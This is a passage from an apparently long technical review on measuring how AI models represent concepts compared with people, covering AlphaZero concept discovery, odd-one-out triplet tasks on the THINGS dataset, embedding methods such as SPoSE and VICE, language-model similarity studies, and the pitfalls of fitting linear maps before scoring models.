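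Jørgensen and Hansen argue that better names would also improve steering. They matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches. On several sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA, a light form of retraining, had in *AxBench* (0.615). Prompting still did better. The scores are not directly comparable, because *AxBench* used a sample of 500 concepts while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the most promising pairs. Their tags also seem to have been easier concepts, since prompting scored higher on them than it had in *AxBench*. Activating the features usually brought the right topic into the text, so they did more than predict the tags. However, the method needs labels to find such features, so it loses the main advantage that sparse autoencoders have over probes.

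### Concepts that nobody has labelled

Probing can only confirm concepts that someone has thought of. Suppose a model has every animal concept that people have, plus an equal number that they lack. Probes could find all of the human concepts, and the result would look like a perfect match.

Research on AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, illustrates this limit. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes for human chess concepts, such as whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. They used existing chess software and their own programs to label up to 100,000 positions per concept. The probes could detect many concepts only after AlphaZero had trained for about 32,000 steps. Probes on the raw board or on an untrained network usually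 did much worse, so AlphaZero had learned to represent these concepts in a form that linear probes could detect more easily.

Probes for threats, as the chess program Stockfish calculates them, did not fit this pattern. They improved at first during AlphaZero's training, then got worse while AlphaZero continued to get stronger. AlphaZero may have developed a different way of assessing threats, but a probe trained on Stockfish's version cannot reveal what it is.

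Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that chess players did not already have, using AlphaZero's own decisions in place of labels. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores possible continuations and prefers one. The researchers assumed that a concept often explains the preference. They looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero weights as possible, such that v·h was higher at each step of the preferred continuation than at the same step of a rejected one. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, they reversed the comparison. They used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, because simple positions were unlikely to contain anything new.

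The fuller preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes a check on concepts with known labels. The vectors correctly separated new positions 99% of the time for concepts that describe which pieces are on the board and 92% of the time for a set of strategic concepts, but only 76% of the time for concepts from Stockfish.

Most of the unlabelled vectors probably represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. One filter tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. They then compared it with a copy trained on random positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

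The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. In one late layer, AlphaZero's positions varied along 8,269 independent directions and the human positions along 7,857. This is weak evidence of new concepts, because the count includes even directions along which the positions barely vary. The researchers then tried to reconstruct each concept's vector from the main directions in each set of games, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the better fit. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

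Finally, Schut and colleagues tested the concepts on four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions. The players first solved positions that illustrated a concept, then studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions, and then tried new ones. They chose AlphaZero's move more often after studying its moves than before. In one example, most players would attack the exposed black king with a rook. AlphaZero moved its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, which was the only way to keep its advantage. The researchers found this concept hard to name and described it only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board.

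The study shows that researchers can find useful directions in a network without starting from a human label. It is less clear that the grandmasters acquired new concepts. There were only four of them, and their improvement could partly reflect greater familiarity with AlphaZero's style. The preprint says the results "show" an improvement, but the journal version says only that they "suggest" one. The novelty filter also compared positions as AlphaZero represents them, which is an indirect measure of what grandmasters know.

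The search is also biased, because it kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn from examples. Many of the 97.6% that failed this test were probably noise, but any concept too foreign for the weaker network to learn would have failed it too.

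## Triplet tasks given to people and models

Triplet tasks can reveal dimensions that nobody has labelled in advance. Researchers look for the dimensions that best explain thousands or millions of choices, then give them names such as "animal-related" or "red". A language model can answer the same questions in words, so researchers don't need access to its activations.

### What a choice records

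The odd-one-out and anchored forms of the task record different information. Someone who picks the plane as the odd one out from a robin, a bat and a plane has judged the robin and the bat more alike than either is to the plane. In the anchored form, the participant says only which of two options is more like a reference item, not how similar the options are to each other.

The third item in a triplet sets the context for comparing the other two, so the choice of triplets affects what researchers measure. If they pick the third item at random from a wide range of things, the effects of context average out, and the result is a general measure of similarity. If they use only animals, they measure how similar two animals seem compared with other animals.

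Choices also avoid differences in how people use rating scales. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) adds that people can choose without being consciously aware of how similar two things seem to them. But a single choice doesn't record how much the odd item seems to differ from the others. A person who finds the plane slightly out of place gives the same answer as one who finds it completely out of place. Only the frequency of each answer over many choices can separate the two cases.

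### The THINGS dataset

Most of the research in this area uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 objects. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from 12,340 people online for *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. These choices cover only about 0.4% of the 1.06 billion possible triplets of objects.

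People often disagree about which object in a triplet is the odd one out. To measure how often, researchers showed each of 1,000 triplets to 25 people. If 15 of them pick the same object, a model's answer can match at most 60% of theirs. The average of this maximum across triplets, called the noise ceiling, is about 67%. Random guessing gives 33%, so a model with 50% accuracy is about halfway between guessing and the ceiling.

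Hebart and colleagues also showed some people the same triplet twice, and these people gave the same answer 86% of the time. This probably overstates their consistency, because the triplet came back after only 16 to 20 others and some people may have remembered their answer. Even so, much of the disagreement between people seems to come from stable individual differences rather than noise, so a model fitted to one person's choices could exceed the 67% ceiling.

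### From similarities to probabilities

To predict choices, researchers need a rule that turns similarities into probabilities. The usual one is the softmax rule. If s(a, b) is the similarity of two items, the probability that a participant treats a and b as the most similar pair, leaving c as the odd one out, is

p = e^s(a,b) / (e^s(a,b) + e^s(a,c) + e^s(b,c)).

Suppose the objects vary on two dimensions, "bird-like" and "able to fly". The robin scores (2, 1), the bat (1, 1) and the plane (0, 1). The similarity of two objects is the inner product of their scores, which is 2×1 + 1×1 = 3 for the robin and the bat, and 1 for each of the other two pairs. The plane is then the odd one out with probability e³/(e³ + e + e), or 0.79. Doubling all three similarities would raise this to 0.96, so the overall size of the scores reflects how consistently people choose.

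If a penguin that scores (2, 0) replaces the plane, the similarity is 4 for the robin and the penguin and 2 for the bat and the penguin. The similarity of the robin and the bat is still 3, but the probability that the participant pairs them falls from 0.79 to 0.24 because the robin is more similar to the penguin than to the bat.

Under the rule, the third item affects the choice only through this competition. But a plane might also make people pay more attention to flight, which would change how similar the robin and the bat seem. A model with fixed scores can't represent that change.

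### Turning choices into a map

Researchers know the choices and have to work out the scores. Sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE) starts with random scores for every object and adjusts them to make the observed choices as probable as possible. It minimises

−Σ log p(observed choice) + λ × (sum of all scores),

with no score allowed below zero. The second term penalises large scores, so most of an object's scores end up close to zero. The result is an embedding, a map that gives each object a position in a space of a few dozen dimensions.

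The restrictions on the scores make the dimensions easier to interpret. Rotating the map leaves every inner product unchanged, so the choices alone can't determine the direction of the axes. But most rotations would make some scores negative or leave fewer near zero. SPoSE therefore favours axes on which a few objects score high and the rest score close to zero, and people can usually name these. The choices are evidence for the distances between objects, but the division into named dimensions depends partly on the sparsity penalty.

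The number of dimensions SPoSE finds depends on the amount of data, so it would be a mistake to read it as the number of dimensions in human thought. SPoSE found 49 dimensions in the first 1.46 million human choices and 66 in the full set. Some of the new dimensions split older ones, for example by separating "green" from "plant-related". Accuracy on new triplets did not improve (64.6% before and 64.1% after), although the model fitted to the full set predicted similarities within categories better.

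Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022) criticised SPoSE for using an arbitrary threshold to decide which dimensions to keep, and for a penalty that can shrink an object's important scores along with the irrelevant ones. Their method, VICE, instead assumes that most scores lie very close to zero and the rest are widely spread. It also estimates each score's uncertainty. A score of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a 99% chance of being above zero, but with a standard deviation of 0.5 the chance is only 84%. VICE keeps a dimension only if more than five objects each have at least a 95% chance of scoring above zero on it. It predicted choices as well as SPoSE or better, and its dimensions varied less between runs with different random starts. Its advantage was largest when data were scarce.

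Ordinal embedding uses distances instead of inner products and suits the anchored form of the task. Each answer, such as "a robin is more like a sparrow than like a penguin", becomes a constraint that one distance should be shorter than another. The algorithm represents items as points and moves them until the distances make the answers as probable as possible. In one version, if the robin's squared distance is 1 to the sparrow and 3 to the penguin, the probability of answering "sparrow" is 1/(1 + e^−2), or 0.88. The axes of the resulting map have no meaning, because any rotation fits the answers equally well.

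Both kinds of map rely on an assumption that psychologists have disputed. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes Amos Tversky's 1977 argument that human similarity judgements break the rules that distances must obey. One rule is that the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, yet people may judge a penguin to be more similar to a robin than a robin is to a penguin. Another is that two things close to a third can't be far from each other. Inner products don't have to follow this second rule, but they are symmetric, as the first rule requires. Odd-one-out choices can't reveal asymmetry in people's judgements, because the task doesn't specify which item to compare to which.

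### How many choices a map needs

A map doesn't need an answer for every triplet, because each object's position affects many triplets. In theory, the number of randomly chosen triplets needed grows in proportion to n·d·log(n), for n objects in d dimensions. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, used this result to plan a study of 128 objects in 30 dimensions. With logarithms to base 2, the formula gives 128 × 30 × 7 = 26,880, which they round to 26,900. The small 2 after the logarithm in their formula is almost certainly a footnote mark rather than an exponent, since squaring would give 188,160. They collected 35,000 choices from each model and set aside a fifth to test the map, which left 28,000 to build it.

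The theory gives only the rate of growth, so 26,880 is only a guide. For THINGS, with 66 dimensions, the same formula gives about 1.3 million, which fits the finding that accuracy had levelled off with the first 1.46 million choices. *VICE* provides a stricter bound. If scores are rounded to the nearest half and none is above 3, about 12 million choices would guarantee that accuracy on new triplets is within 10 percentage points of accuracy on the old ones. Researchers usually need fewer, because the bound covers every possible map, including ones much worse than those the algorithms find.

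### Testing activations or asking the model

Researchers can get a model's answer to a triplet task by computing it from the model's activations or by asking the model the question.

In their 2022 study of image models, Muttenthaler and colleagues ran each photograph in a triplet through a network, found the two photographs whose activations had the highest cosine similarity, and counted the third as the network's odd one out. They then measured how often that photograph matched the human choice.

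Networks that classified photographs more accurately did not match people noticeably better. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with human choices was only 0.10. The correlation was high on a separate set of triplets where the right answer depended on broad object categories, so the method could detect better classification.

A network's training data and objective affected its agreement with people more than its size or design did. Networks with the same design scored very differently when they had different training objectives, while networks of different designs with the same objective scored about the same. The models that agreed best with people were trained on images with captions, or on collections larger and more varied than ImageNet. Agreement was good for triplets that depended on concepts such as food or animals, and poor for those that depended on sport or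 royalty. These results date from 2022 and concern image models, so they don't show what matters in language models.

Asking the model has become more common with language models. Studdiford and colleagues justify it by saying that nobody knows which layers hold the relevant knowledge in different model families, and that a shared task makes the comparison with people fairer. But an answer reflects only what reaches the model's output. A model may represent birds much as people do and still fail to answer because it doesn't follow the instruction. It may also answer from texts it has read about how people classify things.

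Using activations avoids the problem of instructions, but it requires access to the model and a choice of layer and distance measure. Activations also don't show whether the model would use the similarities when it makes a decision. When the network processes each item separately, the third item can't change how it represents the other two.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on 48 objects. For each model, they built one similarity matrix from its choices and another from its activations, then correlated these matrices with each other and with the human matrix.

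| Model | Choices with activations | Choices with people | Activations with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (text only) | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2-VL (text and images) | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Qwen2-VL's match with people appeared moderate when measured by its activations alone and strong when measured by its choices alone. This may be because the model combines information from several layers when it answers, or because cosine distance gives too much weight to features that the answer doesn't depend on. The correlations are consistent with either explanation, but they show that results from the two approaches are not interchangeable.

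### Whether the structure survives a change of task

If a map reflects a model's concepts, other tasks should produce a similar map. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians.

They estimated the human structure from three tasks. Belgian students had listed features of each concept in Dutch, and other people had checked which concepts had which features. In the United States, 18 people made 3,600 anchored triplet choices, and ten people rated the similarity of all 435 pairs from 1 to 7. The three structures agreed well despite differences in task, language and population. Feature lists and triplets shared 96% of the variation in their distances, feature lists and ratings 84%, and triplets and ratings 72%.

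OpenAI's GPT-3 then did all three tasks. The table shows how much of the variation in each human structure its answers accounted for.

| GPT-3's task | Human feature lists | Human triplets | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lists | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Triplets | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

GPT-3's ratings also accounted for less than half of the variation in its own feature lists and triplets. Suresh and colleagues conclude that human concepts have a stable core that supports many tasks. They also conclude that language models may lack such a core, because a Transformer recomputes its representation of a word for every context.

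The disagreement between GPT-3's tasks comes mainly from its ratings. Its feature lists and triplets shared 72% of their variation, as much as human triplets and ratings did. GPT-3 may therefore have had fairly stable concepts but been bad at giving numbers on a scale. Later models seem better at rating, since GPT-4o's ratings of rocks, described earlier, predicted how people sorted them. The choice of concepts also makes agreement easier, because any task that separates tools from reptiles captures most of the structure. The human triplets and ratings separated the two groups clearly but showed little structure within either. A harder test would use many kinds of animals and check whether finer distinctions among them hold across tasks.

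The study is still a useful warning against relying on results from a single task. GPT-3's concepts would have looked close to human ones if it had been given only the triplets, and quite different if it had been given only the ratings.

### Millions of choices from ChatGPT and Gemini

Du and colleagues repeated the full THINGS experiment with models. They collected about 4.7 million odd-one-out choices each from ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, using the triplets that people had answered. Gemini received the photographs, while ChatGPT received written descriptions of them. The researchers then used SPoSE to make a map from each model's choices.

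Accuracy levelled off at about 60 dimensions, but the researchers kept 66 in each map to match the human map, so the number is not a finding about the models. They then tested how well each map predicted new choices from the same source.

| Source of the choices | Map's accuracy | Ceiling | Share of ceiling | Share of the way from guessing to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% | 87% | 74% |
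| Gemini Pro Vision | 63.4% | 73.8% | 86% | 74% |
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% | 95% | 91% |

Du and colleagues report the share of the ceiling that each map reaches. This overstates how well the maps predict choices, because random guessing would reach half of ChatGPT's ceiling. The last column corrects for guessing. The maps miss about a quarter of the regularity in the models' choices, compared with a tenth for people. None of these figures measures agreement between models and people, since each map predicts the choices of the same model or people it was built from.

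The human, ChatGPT and Gemini maps all have dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport. A simple classifier that assigned each object to the nearest of 18 category averages was right 87% of the time with the human map, 83% with ChatGPT's and 78% with Gemini's. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. Only the human map has separate dimensions for white, red and black, and for shapes such as tubes and spheres. The model maps have narrower categories instead, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock.

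The missing colours are unsurprising for ChatGPT, which was given only descriptions. They are more informative for Gemini, which was given the photographs and still relied less on colour than people did. The narrower categories are harder to interpret. Du and colleagues point out that people may group vegetables under food. SPoSE also splits dimensions when it has more information, as it did when the human dataset grew, and Gemini's choices may have provided more because they were more consistent than a crowd's. So a dimension that appears in one map but not another is weaker evidence than a difference in the distances.

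Du and colleagues also used RSA to compare the maps with fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs of natural scenes. They found strong correspondence in regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites this study as evidence that models and brains converge. However, researchers define these regions by their response to broad categories, so any map that separates people and animals from buildings and landscapes should match them fairly well. Recordings from these regions can't show whether the models share the finer structure of human concepts.

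### Which language models choose as people do

Du and colleagues studied two commercial models in depth, while Studdiford and colleagues compared 77 open models, whose designs and training are partly public, to find which characteristics go with a human-like map. Each model answered 35,000 anchored questions about 128 objects, such as whether a lion is more similar to a banjo or a car. The researchers made a map for each model, then rotated, scaled and shifted it to fit the human map from THINGS. The share of the variance in the human map that the fitted map explained (R²) ranged from 0.03 to 0.49.

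Instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests, was the strongest predictor of higher scores. It was associated with an R² about 0.13 higher after the researchers controlled for size, dimensions and other characteristics. Wider layers and a longer maximum context also predicted higher scores. The number of parameters predicted higher scores only before the researchers controlled for the other characteristics.

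The effect of instruction tuning varies greatly between models.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Studdiford and colleagues measured only the models' choices, so their evidence doesn't establish their claim that instruction tuning brings the models' representations closer to human ones. A base model, which has learned only to continue text, may have the right concepts but not treat the prompt as a question to answer. The results in the table fit this explanation. Before tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored far below both the larger Qwen 2.5 and an older Qwen model of the same size (0.29), and it is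 unlikely to have known so much less about things like lions and banjos. Scores on a test of following instructions also correlated with R² (0.68) almost as strongly as scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning did (0.71 and 0.74). Comparing activations before and after tuning would show whether the representations had changed.

Some developers publish their models at several stages of training, so researchers can compare scores between stages. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2's score rose from 0.30 to 0.39 after training on example answers, and reached 0.41 after two further stages. The 7-billion-parameter version's score rose from 0.18 to 0.35 after training on example answers, then fell from 0.36 to 0.24 in the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Too few such models are available to tell which stages matter in general.

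The main findings extended beyond the 128 objects. Instruction tuning was also a strong predictor for 213 emotion words, such as "dread" and "rage". For two models, the researchers collected 1.2 million choices on all 1,854 objects, and the models' scores on the 128 changed little or not at all.

Another weakness of the comparison is that people and models received different stimuli. The human choices in THINGS rely on images, as *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) notes, whereas Studdiford and colleagues gave the models only words. For "bow", one of their 128 objects, people saw a ribbon tied in loops, but a model given the word may represent an archery or violin bow. Words with several meanings did match the human map less well. The questions also differed, since people picked the odd one out and models compared two options with a reference.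 The researchers checked that SPoSE and ordinal embedding give nearly identical maps (an R² of 0.99), but they used the same anchored human answers for both, so this check compares the algorithms, not the two forms of question. Having people answer the anchored questions about the same 128 words would give a better ceiling for the models.

### Training on images

The two studies had different results for multimodal training, which uses images as well as text. According to Xinhua (2025), Du and colleagues found that multimodal models' choices were more consistent with people's. In their results for 48 objects, choices from the multimodal Qwen2-VL correlated with the human data at 0.70, compared with 0.51 for the text-only Llama 3.1. Studdiford and colleagues found that multimodal training had no effect by itself, but predicted an R² about 0.10 lower after controlling for other characteristics.

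The negative result is weak because its standard error of 0.05 puts it right at the threshold of significance, and the researchers acknowledge that they had few multimodal models. But the positive result doesn't isolate the effect of training on images, because Llama and Qwen2-VL differ in many other ways, as do ChatGPT and Gemini. In the main experiment, Gemini also had the photographs that people had judged, while ChatGPT had only descriptions.

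Both results could therefore be right. A model's choices may match people's more closely when it is given the same pictures, even if learning from pictures has not changed how it represents the words. Testing this would require giving one multimodal model the photographs in one run and the words in another, then comparing it with the text model it was built from. The nearest comparison in the ranking by Studdiford and colleagues is between two small Phi-3.5 models from Microsoft that both answered in words. The one with vision scored 0.40 and the one without scored 0.46, but this is only one pair, and the models may differ in other ways.

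### What old word vectors can already do

The revised version of the study by Studdiford and colleagues adds two systems for comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and FastText. They included GPT-5.4 as an approximate upper bound for models that do well on benchmarks, but some open models with much lower benchmark scores matched the human map better. FastText is a much smaller and older system that gives each word one fixed vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it. It can't answer questions or adjust a word's meaning to its context, but its vectors matched the human map notably well.

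FastText's score suggests that simple statistics about which words occur together can recover much of how people group everyday objects. "Lion" and "hyena" appear in similar sentences, and so do "banjo" and "guitar", which is enough to place the words in each pair near each other. A language model could therefore score well without having learned anything about these objects beyond what FastText captures. To claim more, researchers would have to show that the model does better than FastText, preferably on triplets where word statistics and human judgement disagree.

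The models that score badly have learned from far more text than FastText and probably contain the same statistics, so their low scores are more likely to reflect how they handle the question than a lack of information. FastText doesn't have to answer a question, because researchers can use its vectors directly. GPT-5.4 can certainly follow the instruction, so something else must explain its lower score. It might weigh function or biological classification more heavily than people do when they glance at three photographs, but this can't be determined from the R² alone.

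## Fitting a model to human judgements before scoring it

A model can have every feature that people use to judge similarity and still produce different judgements because it weights those features differently. Many researchers therefore fit a linear map to human judgements, apply it to the model's activations and score the result. Fitting usually raises the score, but the higher score supports only the weaker claim that a linear map can bring the model's representations closer to human judgements.

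### Stretching and mixing the activations

In the CKA example, the second network represented flight more strongly than animals. Its inner product was 8 for the robin and the plane but −8 for the robin and the penguin, which makes the penguin the odd one out of the three. Most people would choose the plane. Multiplying the animal unit by 3 and dividing the flight unit by 3 swaps the 8 and the −8, so the plane becomes the odd one out.

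In general, if X is the matrix of activations and W is the map, the fitted similarity matrix is

S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ = XWWᵀXᵀ.

If W is the identity matrix, S is XXᵀ, the similarities in the unmodified model. Researchers call this zero-shot scoring. A diagonal W, as in the example, can only rescale each unit, while a full W can also mix units. For a layer of 1,024 units, a diagonal W has 1,024 adjustable numbers and a full W has more than a million.

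To fit W to odd-one-out choices, researchers put the similarities through the softmax rule and minimise

−(1/N) Σ log p(observed choice) + λR(W),

where N is the number of choices and λ sets the strength of a penalty R. In their 2022 study of image models, Muttenthaler and colleagues penalised the sum of the squared entries of W. If this penalty is too strong, it shrinks W towards zero, which makes all similarities equal and reduces the predictions to guesses. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, instead used

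R(W) = ‖W‖² − (tr W)²/p,

where tr W is the sum of the diagonal entries and p is the number of units. This is the squared distance from W to the nearest map that scales all units equally. Doubling every unit therefore costs nothing, while the map in the example costs 3.56. A strong penalty of this kind returns the model to its original geometry.

### The first fitted comparisons

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, proposed fitting weights to the features of image networks. They used six sets of 120 photographs and collected ten similarity ratings for every pair within a set. They modelled the similarity of photographs i and j as

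s = Σ wₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ,

where fᵢₖ is the activation of unit k for photograph i and wₖ is the unit's weight. This amounts to a diagonal map, except that they also allowed negative weights. The table shows how much of the variance in human ratings the best network, VGG, explained.

| Photographs | Untouched | Fitted, new pairs | Fitted, new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
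| Cars | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Mixed | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The last two columns show results for held-out pairs and held-out photographs, respectively. Both photographs in a new pair may have appeared in other pairs during fitting, so the weights can adapt to them. On average, fitting raised the explained variance from 0.37 to 0.68 for new pairs but only to 0.49 for new photographs, so more than half of the apparent gain disappears under the stricter test. The remaining gain is unlikely to be an accident of fitting, because weights fitted to shuffled data explained less than 0.01 of the variance.

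The weights did not carry over well from one set to another. Those fitted to animals explained only 0.11 of the variance for fruits and 0.02 for furniture, less than the network explained without fitted weights. Peterson and colleagues compare the weights to attention. Someone comparing fruits attends to whatever distinguishes fruits, while the network had learned to separate 1,000 very different classes. They also report scores of 0.53 to 0.63 for weights fitted to five sets and tested on the sixth, but these are hard to interpret because the score for fruits (0.63) is higher than the agreement between the human raters (0.57).

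A second experiment tested the weights on a different task. The researchers grouped new photographs into categories using either the original or the fitted similarities, and 2,880 people learned by trial and error to sort them. When the similarities were based on the network's features, people sorted more accurately with the fitted categories than with the original ones, but when they were based on older, hand-designed image features, people sorted less accurately with the fitted categories. A good fit to one set of ratings thus carried over to new behaviour only when the underlying features were good enough.

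In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted full maps to the much larger THINGS dataset and tested them on objects left out of the fitting. The best models matched 60% to 61.5% of human choices, against a ceiling of about 67%. The same maps improved the models' match with two other datasets, in which people had arranged photographs on a screen, so the maps captured more than how people respond in one task.

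### Training human structure into a model

A fitted map changes the score but not the model. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues retrained the models themselves in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which *Nature* published in November 2025.

Retraining takes many more judgements than people have provided, so the researchers first made a "teacher" that could supply artificial ones. They took a large image model and fitted a linear map to the judgements in THINGS. The map had to reproduce estimated probabilities rather than single choices, so that the teacher's predictions would be uncertain for triplets on which people disagree. The teacher matched 61.7% of human choices in the test data.

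They then used the teacher to sort the photographs in ImageNet into clusters and formed triplets from two photographs in one cluster and one in another. For each triplet, the teacher gave the probability that each pair was the most similar. Finally, they trained several "student" models to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving the students' weights far from their original values.

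Levels, a new dataset collected to test the student models, contains odd-one-out choices from 473 people on three kinds of triplet. Random guessing would match 33% of these choices.

| Photographs in the triplet | Models before | Models after | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| From the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
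| On either side of a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The original models were weakest on broad distinctions. One classifier, for example, placed lizards near plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds before training, and near other animals afterwards. The students' scores measure how often they match the majority's choice. On broad distinctions, they match it more often than an individual person does, which is only 62% of the time, but this doesn't make them more human than people.

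The student models' uncertainty also became more like people's. For broad distinctions, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. Where a retrained model disagreed with an unaligned baseline, every participant agreed more often with the retrained one.

Training also helped with tasks unrelated to similarity judgements. Given a single labelled example per class, the models classified images better in 32 of 40 comparisons. Their accuracy also rose when the test images came from different subgroups than the training images, and it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them. Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute these gains to the human structure. Comparing models before and after training cannot establish this by itself, because the students also learned from a strong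 teacher and may have gained other useful knowledge from it.

The retrained models match human judgements without a map fitted to each test, so the human-like structure is in their activations. A fitted score for an ordinary model doesn't show that its activations contain this structure.

### Testing whether the right model wins

Researchers often fit many models to the same human data and treat the one with the highest score as the most human-like. Avitan and Golan tested whether this works by fitting 20 vision models to 4.5 million human choices from the THINGS dataset, using increasingly flexible maps.

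| Model | Untouched | Diagonal map | Full map |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50, trained on images with captions | 47.8% | 55.8% | 59.6% |
| ViT-L/16, trained to classify images | 53.7% | 55.6% | 59.3% |
| SimCLR, trained without labels | 38.8% | 51.0% | 56.9% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, trained to classify images | 36.9% | 39.9% | 50.7% |
| Average of all 20 | 43.2% | 49.4% | 55.5% |

Fitting cut the gap between the best and worst models from 17 percentage points to 9. It also changed the ranking. SimCLR rose from 17th to 5th, and ViT-L/16's 6-point lead over CLIP disappeared.

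Human data can't show whether a comparison picks the right model, because nobody knows which model is right. Model recovery instead uses artificial data from a known source. Avitan and Golan took one of the fitted models as the source and drew artificial choices from its predicted probabilities. They adjusted these probabilities to make the choices as inconsistent as those of real people, whereas earlier tests on neural networks had mostly used data without noise. They then fitted a new map to the artificial choices for each of the 20 models, including the source, starting from its original activations. If the method works, the source should predict choices about new images best.

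They did this 30 times with each model as the source, for 18 amounts of data. Guessing would identify the source 5% of the time. With a few thousand choices, the source ranked first in fewer than 20% of the simulations. It ranked first in fewer than half with 100,000 choices, and in fewer than 80% even with 4.2 million.

The errors followed a pattern. CLIP ResNet-50 often ranked first when another model had produced the data, while four of the 20 models ranked below second place on average when they were the source themselves. Differences in layer size, which give some maps more adjustable numbers than others, did not explain the errors. Recovery did not improve when the researchers reduced every model to 500 dimensions, which made all the maps the same size.

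With ten more models, recovery levelled off near 70%. The winner had the same type of training objective as the source in only 74% of cases and the same type of architecture in 70%, although there were just three types of objective and two of architecture.

### Why the wrong model wins

Avitan and Golan looked for properties of the models that predicted how far the source would beat each rival. One was how much fitting to human choices shifted a model's geometry, which they measured as 1 minus the correlation between the model's distances before and after fitting. The shift was 0.17 for CLIP ResNet-50 and 0.62 for Inception-ResNet-v2. Sources with large shifts were harder to recover, and rivals with large shifts were less likely to beat the source.

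A likely reason is that all of the artificial data came from models that had already been fitted to people. If the source model's geometry had to change a lot to produce human-like choices, a new map from its original activations has to make the same large change again to predict those choices, using noisy data and against a penalty that favours the original geometry. A rival model whose geometry was closer to people's from the start needs a smaller change.

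The other property was the source's effective dimensionality after fitting, which is roughly the number of directions that account for most of the variation in its activations. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the variances along the main directions, it equals

(Σv)² / Σv².

Four directions with a variance of 4 each give an effective dimensionality of 4. If the variances are 13, 1, 1 and 1, it is about 1.5. Sources with higher effective dimensionality were harder to recover, perhaps because their choices depend on many weak directions that a new map must learn separately.

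The evidence for the shift is stronger than the evidence for dimensionality. When Avitan and Golan used a different measure of dimensionality, its effect was no longer significant, while the effect of the shift remained. Both results are correlations across only 20 models.

More flexible maps predict human choices better but make the source model harder to identify. Simulations showed this tradeoff across untouched activations, diagonal maps, narrow maps and full maps. A researcher who always chooses the method that predicts best will therefore choose the one that is worst at telling models apart.

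The 80% figure applies to these 20 models and this task, and results may differ for brain recordings. Real comparisons are also harder because none of the candidate models produced the human choices. A method should therefore at least be able to identify the model that produced the data when it is among the candidates, and fitting full maps did not do this reliably.

### Structure that can be extracted

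A good fitted score shows that a linear map can extract human-like similarities from the model's activations, but not that the model organises its activations that way, just as a successful probe does not show that a model uses a concept. In the robin example, anything that depends on the network's original distances, such as a search for similar photographs, would still pair the robin with the plane. Reporting the score before fitting and the size of the shift alongside the fitted score would show how much the match depends on the fitting.

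Some fitting is still justified because people also differ from one another. If the two networks in the CKA example were people, their score without fitting would be only 0.22, but nobody would conclude that one of them lacked human concepts. Requiring a model to match without fitting can therefore be a stricter standard than people would meet.

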